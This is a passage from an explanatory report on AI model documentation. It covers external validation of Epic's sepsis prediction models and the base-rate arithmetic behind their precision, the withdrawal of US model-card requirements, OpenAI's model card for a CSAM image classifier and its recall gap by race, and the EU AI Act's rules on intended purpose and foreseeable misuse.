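Other results fit this explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study at another hospital that identified sepsis from diagnostic codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. It also cites a test in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers used only scores from before treatment began. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the lower figure as no better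 than a coin toss.

HealthITAnalytics reports that Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who worked on that test, suspected that some of the model's data reflected clinicians' own suspicions. For instance, the first version used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who prescribes them may already suspect sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

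Readers could not have learned any of this from a model card that gave only an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. If the card had also included the sentence "we timed sepsis from the moment a clinician responded to it", a careful reader would have had reason to doubt that the model could give early warning.

### The second version

Epic released a redesigned model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, is trained on a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and lets each hospital train it on its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold that would catch 60% of cases.

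| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These results are close to Epic's own, which gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The new version also did better than the old one everywhere when the researchers ran both on the same patients. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its precision from 7% to 14%. This comparison is fairer than one with the AUC of 0.63 from 2021, because the earlier study defined sepsis differently and didn't include people the emergency department sent home.

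The new version also depends less on clinicians' suspicions. Its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted just the scores from before anyone ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Dutta and colleagues saw a larger drop in one of their checks at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate test.

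The 60% recall excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count available. The researchers left them out because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total.

Local training also limits what Epic can document, because each hospital ends up with a slightly different model whose accuracy Epic can't state in advance. All four health systems in the study had trained the model on their own records, so the results don't show how well it works without local training.

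Many hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. It's unclear whether either version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues mention one study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the original model. But the hospital may have started to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no one.

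### Why accuracy drops in a new setting

One reason is that patients differ between hospitals. The first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Very ill patients often have abnormal readings even without sepsis, so sepsis is harder to detect. At Mass General Brigham, the new version's AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

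Which patients a test includes can therefore change the headline figure a lot. More than two-thirds of the visits at Mass General Brigham ended with the emergency department sending the patient home. Giving someone with a sprained ankle a lower score than someone with sepsis raises a model's AUC, though doctors don't need help telling those patients apart. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

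Hospitals also record data differently. The rule about blood counts excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10% at Emory, partly because hospitals vary in how quickly they draw and process blood. A model that relies on nurses' observations or medication orders will also work differently where staff enter them later or less often. Billing habits vary too, so Epic's original definition of sepsis was a poor guide to what other hospitals would find.

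The results depend on how researchers define the outcome, even when the patients and scores are the same. Dutta and colleagues showed this by applying three common definitions of sepsis to 198,494 visits. The precision figures below are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

| Definition | Main purpose | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
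| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A developer could truthfully advertise a high AUC by choosing SEP-1 or high precision by choosing Sepsis-3. The model ranks patients best under SEP-1, but that definition counts fewer than half as many cases, so more of the alerts are wrong.

### Redoing the sum for another hospital

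The share of patients who have the condition is called the base rate, and it affects precision even if the model works equally well everywhere:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [(recall × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all patients who have sepsis and trigger an alert, and the last term is the share who trigger an alert without having sepsis.

The Michigan figures from 2021 were a recall of 0.33 and a specificity of 0.83. At those rates, in a hospital with 10,000 stays a year and a sepsis base rate of 7%, the model would flag 231 of the 700 patients with sepsis. It would also flag 17% of the other 9,300, which is 1,581 false alarms. Its precision would be 231 ÷ 1,812, or about 13%.

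If the base rate is 2%, only 200 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 66 of them. It also wrongly flags 1,666 of the 9,800 patients without sepsis. Precision falls to 66 ÷ 1,732, or about 4%. Staff would have to check 26 patients instead of eight to find one case, though the model hasn't changed.

Real results show the same effect. The new version ranked patients better at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but its precision was lower at MetroHealth (20% against 26%) because sepsis was much rarer there. In the two county emergency departments, the original version had a specificity of 95.3%, far higher than at Michigan, but its precision was only 7.6%. These figures and its recall of 14.7% imply a base rate of about 2.6%.

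A reader can do this calculation only if the documentation includes the figures it needs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports a recall of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a base rate of 3.3% for the new version. With these figures, the formula gives a precision of 14.6%, close to the 14.5% the study reports. A hospital where 1% of patients develop sepsis can use its own base rate instead and expect a precision of about 5%.

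A card for a model like this should therefore state:

- how the developer defined the outcome and timed its onset
- recall and specificity at each recommended threshold, as well as the AUC
- the base rate in the test data, and which patients the test included
- which patients or time periods the test left out
- whether the figures count patients or individual alerts

The last item can make a large difference. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that a hospital would have to handle 4 to 8 alerts for each one followed by sepsis at any point in the stay, but 21 to 35 for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

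The simplest way to provide most of this is to publish the four counts behind the rates, as in the Michigan table. For the original model, one sentence would have covered the essentials: "At a score of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of other patients, in a hospital where 7% of adult inpatients had sepsis." The developer can write that without predicting which hospitals will buy the model.

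This calculation gives only a first estimate, because it assumes that recall and specificity stay the same, and results from the four health systems show that they may not. A local test is better. Before deciding whether to use the new version, Mass General Brigham ran it for more than five months, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. Hospitals that don't run a local test depend on what the developer tells them, and Wong, Currey and colleagues say that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients.

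### Labels for clinical models

Several groups have designed model cards for medicine. In 2020, researchers at Duke University proposed the Model Facts label, a one-page summary for doctors and nurses, who apparently never saw OpenAI's warning about Whisper.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, released a longer form for developers, the *Applied Model Card Template* (2024). It has fields for the intended use and workflow, the intended users, the target patients, and "cautioned out-of-scope settings and use cases". The 2019 template for model cards asks about out-of-scope uses but not out-of-scope settings. This difference is important in the sepsis case because the use was the same everywhere and only the setting changed. For the original Epic model, a developer could have written "not tested in cancer centres" or "not tested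 where fewer than 3% of patients develop sepsis", if those were the facts.

The template is weaker on performance figures. It has spaces for results on usefulness, fairness and safety, each with an interpretation and a description of the test data, but no separate field for the threshold, the base rate or the definition used to judge whether the model was right. A careful developer could include these under the existing headings, but the template also lets a developer enter only "AUC 0.83" as the result and "405,000 patient encounters" as the test data, and a hospital couldn't work out from those entries how many alerts would be false.

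### A US rule that lasted two years

American developers of health software had a legal reason to provide some of this information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies patient-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in certain Medicare programmes. According to Healthcare Dive, the HTI-1 rule required certified software to let users see how a predictive tool should be used, along with its known risks or inappropriate uses. The rule took effect in March 2024, and developers had to comply from 31 December, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

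The rule listed 31 "source attributes" for tools such as sepsis alerts. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these included who had built and paid for the tool, the intended patients, the training data, how the developer had validated it and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the duty applied to predictive tools that a developer supplied as part of certified software. A hospital that bought a separate product therefore couldn't count on getting the same information.

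About a year after the compliance date, ONC proposed to "fully remove" these requirements, which it called the AI model card. The proposal, which the agency summarises in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would also have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026. It removes only 14 criteria, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. But it still removes the model card requirements, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, so the requirements will have applied for about two years.

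ONC's main argument is about cost. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), says that dropping unnecessary requirements will give developers more time to work on what hospitals and doctors need, bring in more competitors and give buyers more choice. The agency expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but that figure doesn't show what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of patient-record software, welcomed the rule in general terms without mentioning model cards.

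The agency also argued that model cards had no demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. This is a reasonable challenge to mandatory documentation, since trials of other risk documents have mostly measured what readers thought of them, and a hospital could receive all 31 attributes without anyone reading them. However, ONC made the argument after only a year of compliance, which left little time to study the effects, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that the cards were useless.

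But the requirement existed to help clinicians and hospitals understand a tool's limits before using it, as Digital Health Insights explains. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* describes the requirements as narrow but among the few of their kind. Nonalgorithmic complains that the government has stopped asking vendors to explain their models to health systems.

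The history of the Epic model gives each side some support. Epic already gave its customers an information sheet with an AUC, and the figure misled them until outsiders tested the model. A rule that vendors could satisfy with a similar figure wouldn't have prevented this. But the attributes also covered how the developer had validated the tool, and a reader might have learned from them that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes. A better rule might have required fewer items, including the ones needed to estimate local precision.

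Hospitals can still write such demands into their contracts, using CHAI's template or their own list. A large hospital system can also test a model silently before using it, as Mass General Brigham did. A small hospital with no data analysts and little bargaining power has fewer options, and its vendor will soon be able to keep federal certification without providing these details.

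## An image classifier whose documentation reports its failures

Makers of tools that detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM) have traditionally disclosed little about how well those tools work. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a detailed model card for a new image classifier. It is the first model card for any CSAM classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, which makes free safety software, isn't a neutral judge because it worked with OpenAI on the launch.

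Platforms have long compared uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, a method called hash matching. Unlike hash matching, a classifier can recognise an image that nobody has catalogued, because it estimates from the picture itself how likely the image is to show abuse.

### What the card covers

OpenAI's classifier gives each image a score and a separate signal for whether the image may be AI-generated. It is intended for organisations that want to find new material and decide what to review first. According to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), OpenAI cautions that a score alone can't establish that an image shows abuse and that an expert has to review the image.

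OpenAI hosts the classifier, which helps it back up that caution by controlling access. The classifier is free, but organisations have to apply, and OpenAI approves only those that can review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that collects such reports.

NCMEC also helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. The card has sections on the make-up of this dataset and on removing duplicates, which matters because testing the model on images used in training makes the results look too good. OpenAI reports results for photographs and AI-generated images, and by estimated age, race and sex. The known limitations include weaker performance on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups. OpenAI also states it hasn't tested the classifier on video.

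### Test images and live images

OpenAI evaluated the classifier on a held-out test set and on live images, and explains in the card why precision can differ greatly between the two. Most of the difference probably comes from the base rate, as with the sepsis alerts, because abuse images are much rarer among ordinary uploads than in a test set built from past cases.

OpenAI used images uploaded to ChatGPT for the live evaluation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abuse images, which would make each flag about twice as likely to be right.

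These figures express one result in two ways. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 showed abuse. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so precision would rise from 10% to 19%. But the same improvement could also mean a rise from 1% to about 2%, and a platform that has to hire reviewers needs to know which is closer to the truth. The figures may also differ on a photo-sharing site, where people upload different kinds of images.

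Finding the same number of images as before doesn't show how many both tools missed. Reviewers could check a random sample of unflagged uploads for missed images, but the sample would have to be enormous. If one unflagged image in a million showed abuse, a sample of 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of including one. A developer therefore needs a labelled test set to measure recall, even though the set doesn't resemble live uploads.

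Three companies that tried the classifier early also reported results, each using a different measure:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision, but only for the highest scores |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company acted on a flag, which also depends on its rules |
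| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall, but only for one kind of image |

Comparing 72% with "one in four" doesn't show that the classifier worked much better at fal, because a high-confidence flag is more likely to be right than an average one, and a company might not ban someone over every correct flag.

### A gap between groups

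Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, draw attention to the classifier's results by race. Its main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images in the first group, 2.5 to 4 times the share it missed in the others.

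A platform can use these figures to estimate its own recall, which depends on whose images it receives. Take 87% as a typical rate for the other groups. If 10% of the abuse images on a service would carry the tag "Black", the classifier should find about 84% of the total:

0.10 × 61.3% + 0.90 × 87% = 84.4%

If 90% would carry it, the share found falls to about 64%. A service used mainly in West Africa might therefore get much worse results than one used mainly in Scandinavia with the same model and threshold, and a single overall figure would not have shown the difference.

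The platform can't set a lower threshold only for Black children, because it doesn't know who is in a new image. It would need another model to predict this, and that model would make its own mistakes. The platform could instead lower the threshold for everyone, but this would produce more false alarms. Suppose it raised recall for the worst-served group from 61% to 75% but increased the number of flags from 200 a day to 600. If a reviewer can check 100 images a day, the platform would need six reviewers instead of two. It could also keep the old threshold for urgent review and put images with slightly lower scores in a slower queue.

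Whether any of this works depends on how the missed images scored. If most fell just below the threshold, a second queue would catch many of them. If most scored near zero, no practical threshold would, and the platform would have to rely more on user reports and hash matching. The 61.3% figure doesn't show which is the case, so a platform also needs recall and precision at several thresholds. Rodriguez and colleagues say the card gives substantial detail on that trade-off. Either way, the gap is a good reason not to treat an unflagged image as cleared, especially if a user has reported it.

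A recall figure also doesn't show whether false alarms differ between groups. A model with lower recall for one group may flag that group's images less often overall, including harmless ones, or it may be worse at telling the group's harmful images from its harmless ones. The figure doesn't show why recall is lower either. The cause could be too few training images, poor lighting or something else. Rodriguez and colleagues say OpenAI should investigate and show improvement.

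The number of test images in each group also matters. If the 61.3% came from 100 images, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, and with 1,000 images it would be about 3. With 100 or more images in each group, a gap of at least 23 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

It is harder to know how large the gap would be on other data. Rodriguez and colleagues make their warning conditional on a realistic test set. Past cases are ones that somebody detected, so they may underrepresent abuse that existing tools and moderators tend to miss. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as Britain's Child Abuse Imagery Database, probably perform differently.

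The categories are also a problem because, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which is what an image model responds to. "Black" covers a wide range of skin tones, and a tagger in Brazil might sort the same images differently. If the model's weakness is with dark skin in dim light, it also affects some children in the other groups, and the averages for those groups hide it. Results by skin tone and lighting would help settle this.

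### The fear of going first

Rodriguez and colleagues name fear of criticism, or even liability, as a major obstacle to developers disclosing figures like 61.3%. Earlier in 2026, three of them and two other writers described a "tragedy of first movers", in which legal limits on handling the images and the difficulty of evaluation discourage anyone from publishing first.

They answer that no child should be missed because a system performs poorly, and that this is why developers need to disclose the risks: "Hiding them doesn't make them go away." Without published figures, nobody can tell whether one classifier is better than another. Researchers have found similar disparities in text moderation and image filtering for years, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect other child safety classifiers to have them too. OpenAI's classifier may look worse than its rivals only because OpenAI published its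 results.

This is a strong argument for why the public should want disclosure, but it doesn't remove the risk to the company. A lawyer could still quote the 61.3% in court, while a rival that never ran the test would have no such number for a lawyer to quote. Rodriguez and colleagues also cite evidence that transparency reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that public audits reduced bias at the companies they targeted, compared with other companies. That finding shows that companies respond when outsiders publish figures about them, but it doesn't show that companies will volunteer those figures.

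OpenAI may also have risked less than other developers by reporting its classifier's failures, because it gives the classifier away. A company that sells one could lose customers by admitting that it misses four in ten images of some children. Its customers could weaken the incentive to withhold that figure by asking for it before they buy.

ROOST applies mild pressure through its free review tool, Coop, which shows a model card for every outside classifier that a platform connects to it, even if all the fields are empty. In its card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent benchmarks. These would help with the first-mover problem, because an outside body would publish everyone's results together.

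The praise comes from people with some stake in the subject. Camille François, one of the five writers, works at ROOST, and Margaret Mitchell led the 2018 paper that proposed model cards. They still criticize the gap, and readers can check their main figures against the card.

### A disclaimer and a measured limit

OpenAI could have described the same weakness in the way that most developers do. Here are two invented entries for a model card:

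> **Disclaimer:** Performance may vary across demographic groups. Users are responsible for evaluating the model before deployment.

> We tested the main signal at threshold X on abuse images from past cases. It flagged 61.3% of those tagged as Black and 84.5% to 90.3% of those in the other groups. We don't know what caused the gap. An unflagged image may not be safe, and recall is likely to be lower if many of your users are Black.

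Both are true, but the disclaimer would fit almost any model. It would still be true if the gap were two points or ran in the other direction, so a platform can't use it to choose a threshold or plan its staffing. The measured limit is specific to this model, and someone could prove it wrong.

OpenAI made both kinds of statement in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), its announcement of a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing. It first warned that the classifier was "not fully reliable", which a teacher could reasonably take to mean that it was usually right. It then reported that the classifier had identified only 26% of the AI-written texts in a difficult test set. If that rate held for 100 AI-written essays, the tool would miss 74, so a teacher could conclude very little from a clean result. OpenAI withdrew the tool less than six months later because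 of its low accuracy.

Reporting a measured limit has drawbacks. The measurement goes out of date when the developer retrains the model, and a figure with a decimal point can look more certain than it is. It also requires suitable test data, which most developers in this field can't gather themselves because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI needed NCMEC's help. A statement that the developer hasn't tested something, such as OpenAI's about video, is still more useful than a general warning, because the reader knows what to test or avoid.

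### Letting readers test the model

Even a precise figure describes the developer's test data, not the reader's. Crisan and colleagues explored whether a model card could let readers try the model themselves. They used a sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative.

The researchers first interviewed ten experts, mostly in AI ethics and language technology, for about an hour each. The experts looked at a standard model card, an automatically generated report on the model's accuracy for different subsets of data, and a mock-up of an interactive card. The mock-up let readers type in sentences, upload data, compare it with the training data on a chart, and define new groups to see results for. The researchers then built a working version and tested it with 20 analysts who weren't experts in machine-learning models but used them at work.

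The experts found the standard card better suited to engineers. One said it read like the summary of an academic paper, and another thought terms such as "precision" and "recall" would confuse a layperson. An AI ethics lead said definitions wouldn't be enough and asked for an explanation of "why this matters". Others wanted the card to suggest which groups to look at, because people without training don't know what to ask.

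A warning about unsuitable uses needs the same kind of explanation. Suppose a card says that a sentiment model is "not intended for medical text". An analyst who wants to sort messages from patients might wonder whether the warning covers complaints about parking. If the analyst can type in "the biopsy was negative" and see the model label it as bad news, they will understand the reason for the warning, and they may find that the model handles the parking complaints well.

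A few typed sentences can show that a failure exists, but not how common it is. An analyst who tries five easy sentences and gets five right answers may trust the model too much. Crisan and colleagues wanted to encourage "productive skepticism" instead, and their working version included warnings about the age of the training data. Uploading a few hundred labelled examples would give a better estimate of how often the model fails, but the analyst has to label them first.

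Crisan and colleagues concluded that interactive features can help non-experts if designers also pay attention to plain language, visual cues and warnings. Participants in both studies thought an interactive card would be useful for keeping records and helping an organisation agree on how to use a model. These are opinions from interviews, so they don't show that readers of such a card choose better models or avoid more mistakes.

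Analysts also can't learn from an interactive card how a model's purpose might harm someone. And it can be unclear which model the reader is testing. The sentiment classifier, for example, was a fine-tuned version of a compressed general language model, so the researchers had to combine the text of two cards to describe it.

Readers can't test OpenAI's image classifier by uploading their own images, but an interactive card wouldn't need to show or share any. OpenAI or NCMEC could store the score and labels for each test image, then let approved organisations choose a threshold and see recall and false alarms by age group, race or type of image. A platform used mostly by teenagers could then look up the figures that applied to it.

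## What the EU AI Act requires developers to foresee

OpenAI published its image classifier's failures voluntarily, but the European Union's AI Act will require some developers to record similar facts and, before selling a system, to consider how people might misuse it. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages, and lawmakers postponed several of them in July 2026.

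Most duties fall on the *provider*, which develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a system in its work. The Act treats models and systems differently. A language model is a model, while a chatbot or hiring tool built on it is a system. Providers of high-risk systems have the most to document. High-risk systems include those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, and some that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

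### Purpose and misuse

*Article 3* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, defines the intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider sets it through the instructions, the technical documentation, and any sales or advertising material. Including advertising makes it harder for a provider to rule out a use in the small print while promoting it elsewhere. For example, Jigsaw promoted a gaming platform that used Perspective's scores to ban players. A regulator could count that kind of promotion as evidence of the intended purpose, even if the documentation excluded the use.

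Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside a system's intended purpose which "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The term is much wider than misuse in the everyday sense because nobody has to intend harm. If the provider of a smile detector had listed only photo captions as its purpose, Canon's office door would count as misuse, as long as that use was reasonably foreseeable. The definition covers many out-of-scope and unlisted uses as well as deliberate abuse.

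The idea of foreseeable misuse comes from product safety. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 required manufacturers to consider predictable uses that went against the instructions, such as a worker reaching past a guard to clear a jam. The idea suits machinery because a press has a few moving parts and can hurt someone in a limited number of ways. The AI Act extends it to interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

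The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, takes AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and returns it to that older body of law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2028.

### What the provider of a high-risk system must document

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows how the duties differ for purpose and misuse:

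| Requirement | Intended purpose | Reasonably foreseeable misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify, analyse and evaluate known and reasonably foreseeable risks | Evaluate the risks that may emerge |
| Instructions for use | State the purpose, the accuracy and what could change it, and describe circumstances that could create risks | Describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks |
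| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can prevent or reduce the risks | The same |

The entry on accuracy nearly requires providers to report out-of-domain performance. A provider has to state the accuracy it measured, the metrics it used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. For a sepsis alert, those would surely include use in a hospital where sepsis is rarer than in the test data. But the Act doesn't prescribe a metric, so a provider might still try to report only a single AUC. The provider must report results for specific groups only "when appropriate", so people could disagree about whether it has to disclose a gap like the one in OpenAI's image classifier.

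The duty is also limited to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a misuse that only produced bad research, such as measuring political incivility with a toxicity score, would probably fall outside it. It excludes risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce through design or by giving people technical information.

The Act also requires deployers to monitor the system, tell the provider about serious incidents, and stop using it if they have reason to think it is dangerous. Providers must collect information from the system's use and look for risks they failed to foresee. A developer who publishes a model card on Hugging Face usually has no comparable source of reports.

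### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own systems. It has no single purpose against which to define misuse, so the Act mostly doesn't require its provider to analyse misuse. Instead, the provider has to supply two sets of information.

One set of documentation is for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, which can ask for it at any time. The other is for companies that want to build the model into a system. According to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, these companies need to understand the model both to integrate it and to meet their own legal duties. The lists of required contents, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XI* and Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, both begin with the tasks the provider intends the model to perform, the kinds of systems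 that can include it, and any acceptable use policy. Neither list includes foreseeable misuse. The provider doesn't have to publish either set, so a researcher or a patient may never see them.

Many open-weight developers can avoid both sets of requirements. The Act exempts a model released under a free and open-source licence if the developer publishes the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

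Foresight matters more for models that pose a systemic risk, because the definition of that risk covers reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, security or society from the most advanced models. Chae and colleagues note that the Act's duty to disclose safety risks applies mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That threshold excludes most models on Hugging Face, including many that people might build into hiring or medical tools.

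### The form's fields on uses

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) contains a Model Documentation Form that gathers the required information in one place and includes two fields about uses.

In the first field, the provider describes either the intended uses or the uses it restricts or prohibits. IBF Solutions' copy of the form gives a recommended length of 200 words and examples such as translation, programming assistance and customer support. The provider may enter "N/A" if its licence is incompatible with specifying uses. In the second field, which Dastra also reproduces, the provider describes the kinds of AI systems that can include the model.

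The either-or choice is a serious weakness. A provider can list uses such as translation and customer support without naming any to avoid, or list prohibited uses without saying what the model does well. Neither option requires the provider to explain how the model fails at tasks that its developer neither recommends nor forbids, which is what a doctor using Whisper would need to know. The recommended length also leaves little room for detail. A provider covering the 46 domains in ExploreGen would have about four words for each.

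The "N/A" option could apply to many popular models, since most have permissive licences. It makes some sense for restrictions, which can conflict with such a licence, but less for intended uses, because a developer can say that a model is good at translation without forbidding other uses.

Still, many providers will complete a short form, regulators can compare the answers, and a company choosing a model can read it in a few minutes. A provider can also write more than the form recommends.

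### When a change of purpose transfers the duties

A company can take on a provider's duties for a high-risk system without having built it. Under the Act, this happens if the company:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

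The third route worries lawyers most. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb". CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft's use policy forbids screening job applications with Copilot, its AI assistant, but someone at a customer's company does it anyway. The company could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it.

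The Act can also be read differently, because it defines the intended purpose by what the provider has written. On this reading, an employee who pastes CVs into Copilot may only be misusing the system, not changing its purpose. This argument is much weaker for a company that repackages Copilot as a recruitment service for its branches. Regulators will have to decide where to draw the line between these cases.

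After a transfer, the original provider is no longer responsible for that system but must help the new provider. Under the European Union's amendments, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where relevant. Authorities can fine companies that fail to meet these duties.

However, the original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that never wanted its chatbot used for hiring, but a customer who becomes a provider by accident, and probably knows least about the system, may have no right to the information it needs.

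### A tool for ranking job applicants

Suppose a developer sells access to a general language model. Another company, the toolmaker, uses the model to build software that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys the software.

The toolmaker is the provider of the ranking tool from the start, because it built a new system and sells it under its own name, so no duties have to move from the developer. The toolmaker also can't claim that its product is too minor to count as high-risk, because the Act doesn't allow that exception for systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their personal details is almost certainly profiling. Software that only converted CVs to a standard layout might qualify for the exception because it performs a narrow procedural task, though its provider would have to document the reasons.

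| Company | What it has to document or keep |
|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's intended tasks, suitable kinds of systems, use policy and technical details, for the AI Office and the toolmaker |
| Toolmaker | The risk analysis, technical documentation, test results and instructions for the ranking tool |
| Supermarket chain | The tool's automatic logs, for at least six months, and reports of serious incidents |

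The toolmaker might state the purpose as ranking applicants for shop work from CVs in German, for a recruiter who reads every application. It could then foresee several misuses:

- A busy recruiter reads only the top ten applications.
- A branch in Portugal submits CVs in a language the toolmaker never tested.
- A manager ranks existing staff to decide whom to dismiss.
- Applicants write their CVs with the same language model, and the tool favours its style.

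The last of these shows why the definition includes interaction with other AI systems, which a manufacturer of presses never had to consider. The toolmaker could test for the problem by submitting two versions of the same work history, one written by a person and one by the model.

Other risks depend on facts that only the developer may have, such as whether the model treats names from different countries differently. The standard information for downstream companies doesn't have to include these facts, but the Act does require a toolmaker and its model supplier to have a written agreement covering the information and technical access the toolmaker needs to comply. The toolmaker should ask for test results before it signs.

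This arrangement is awkward for open-weight models because a developer can hardly negotiate with everyone who downloads its model. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt from needing such an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A developer might argue that its licence is the agreement, but a standard licence such as Apache 2.0 doesn't describe how a model fails.

Supervision in the example is also split between the AI Office, which supervises the model, and a national authority, which supervises the ranking tool. If one company had made both, the AI Office would generally supervise both.

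### The position in December 2026

None of the toolmaker's high-risk duties apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* lists recruitment among the uses affected by the first delay.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | Has applied since August 2025. The AI Office can enforce it for newer models, and from August 2027 for those already on the market in August 2025 |
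| Ban on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Has applied since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The enforcement dates for general-purpose models come from Hill (2025), *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the others from the amending regulation.

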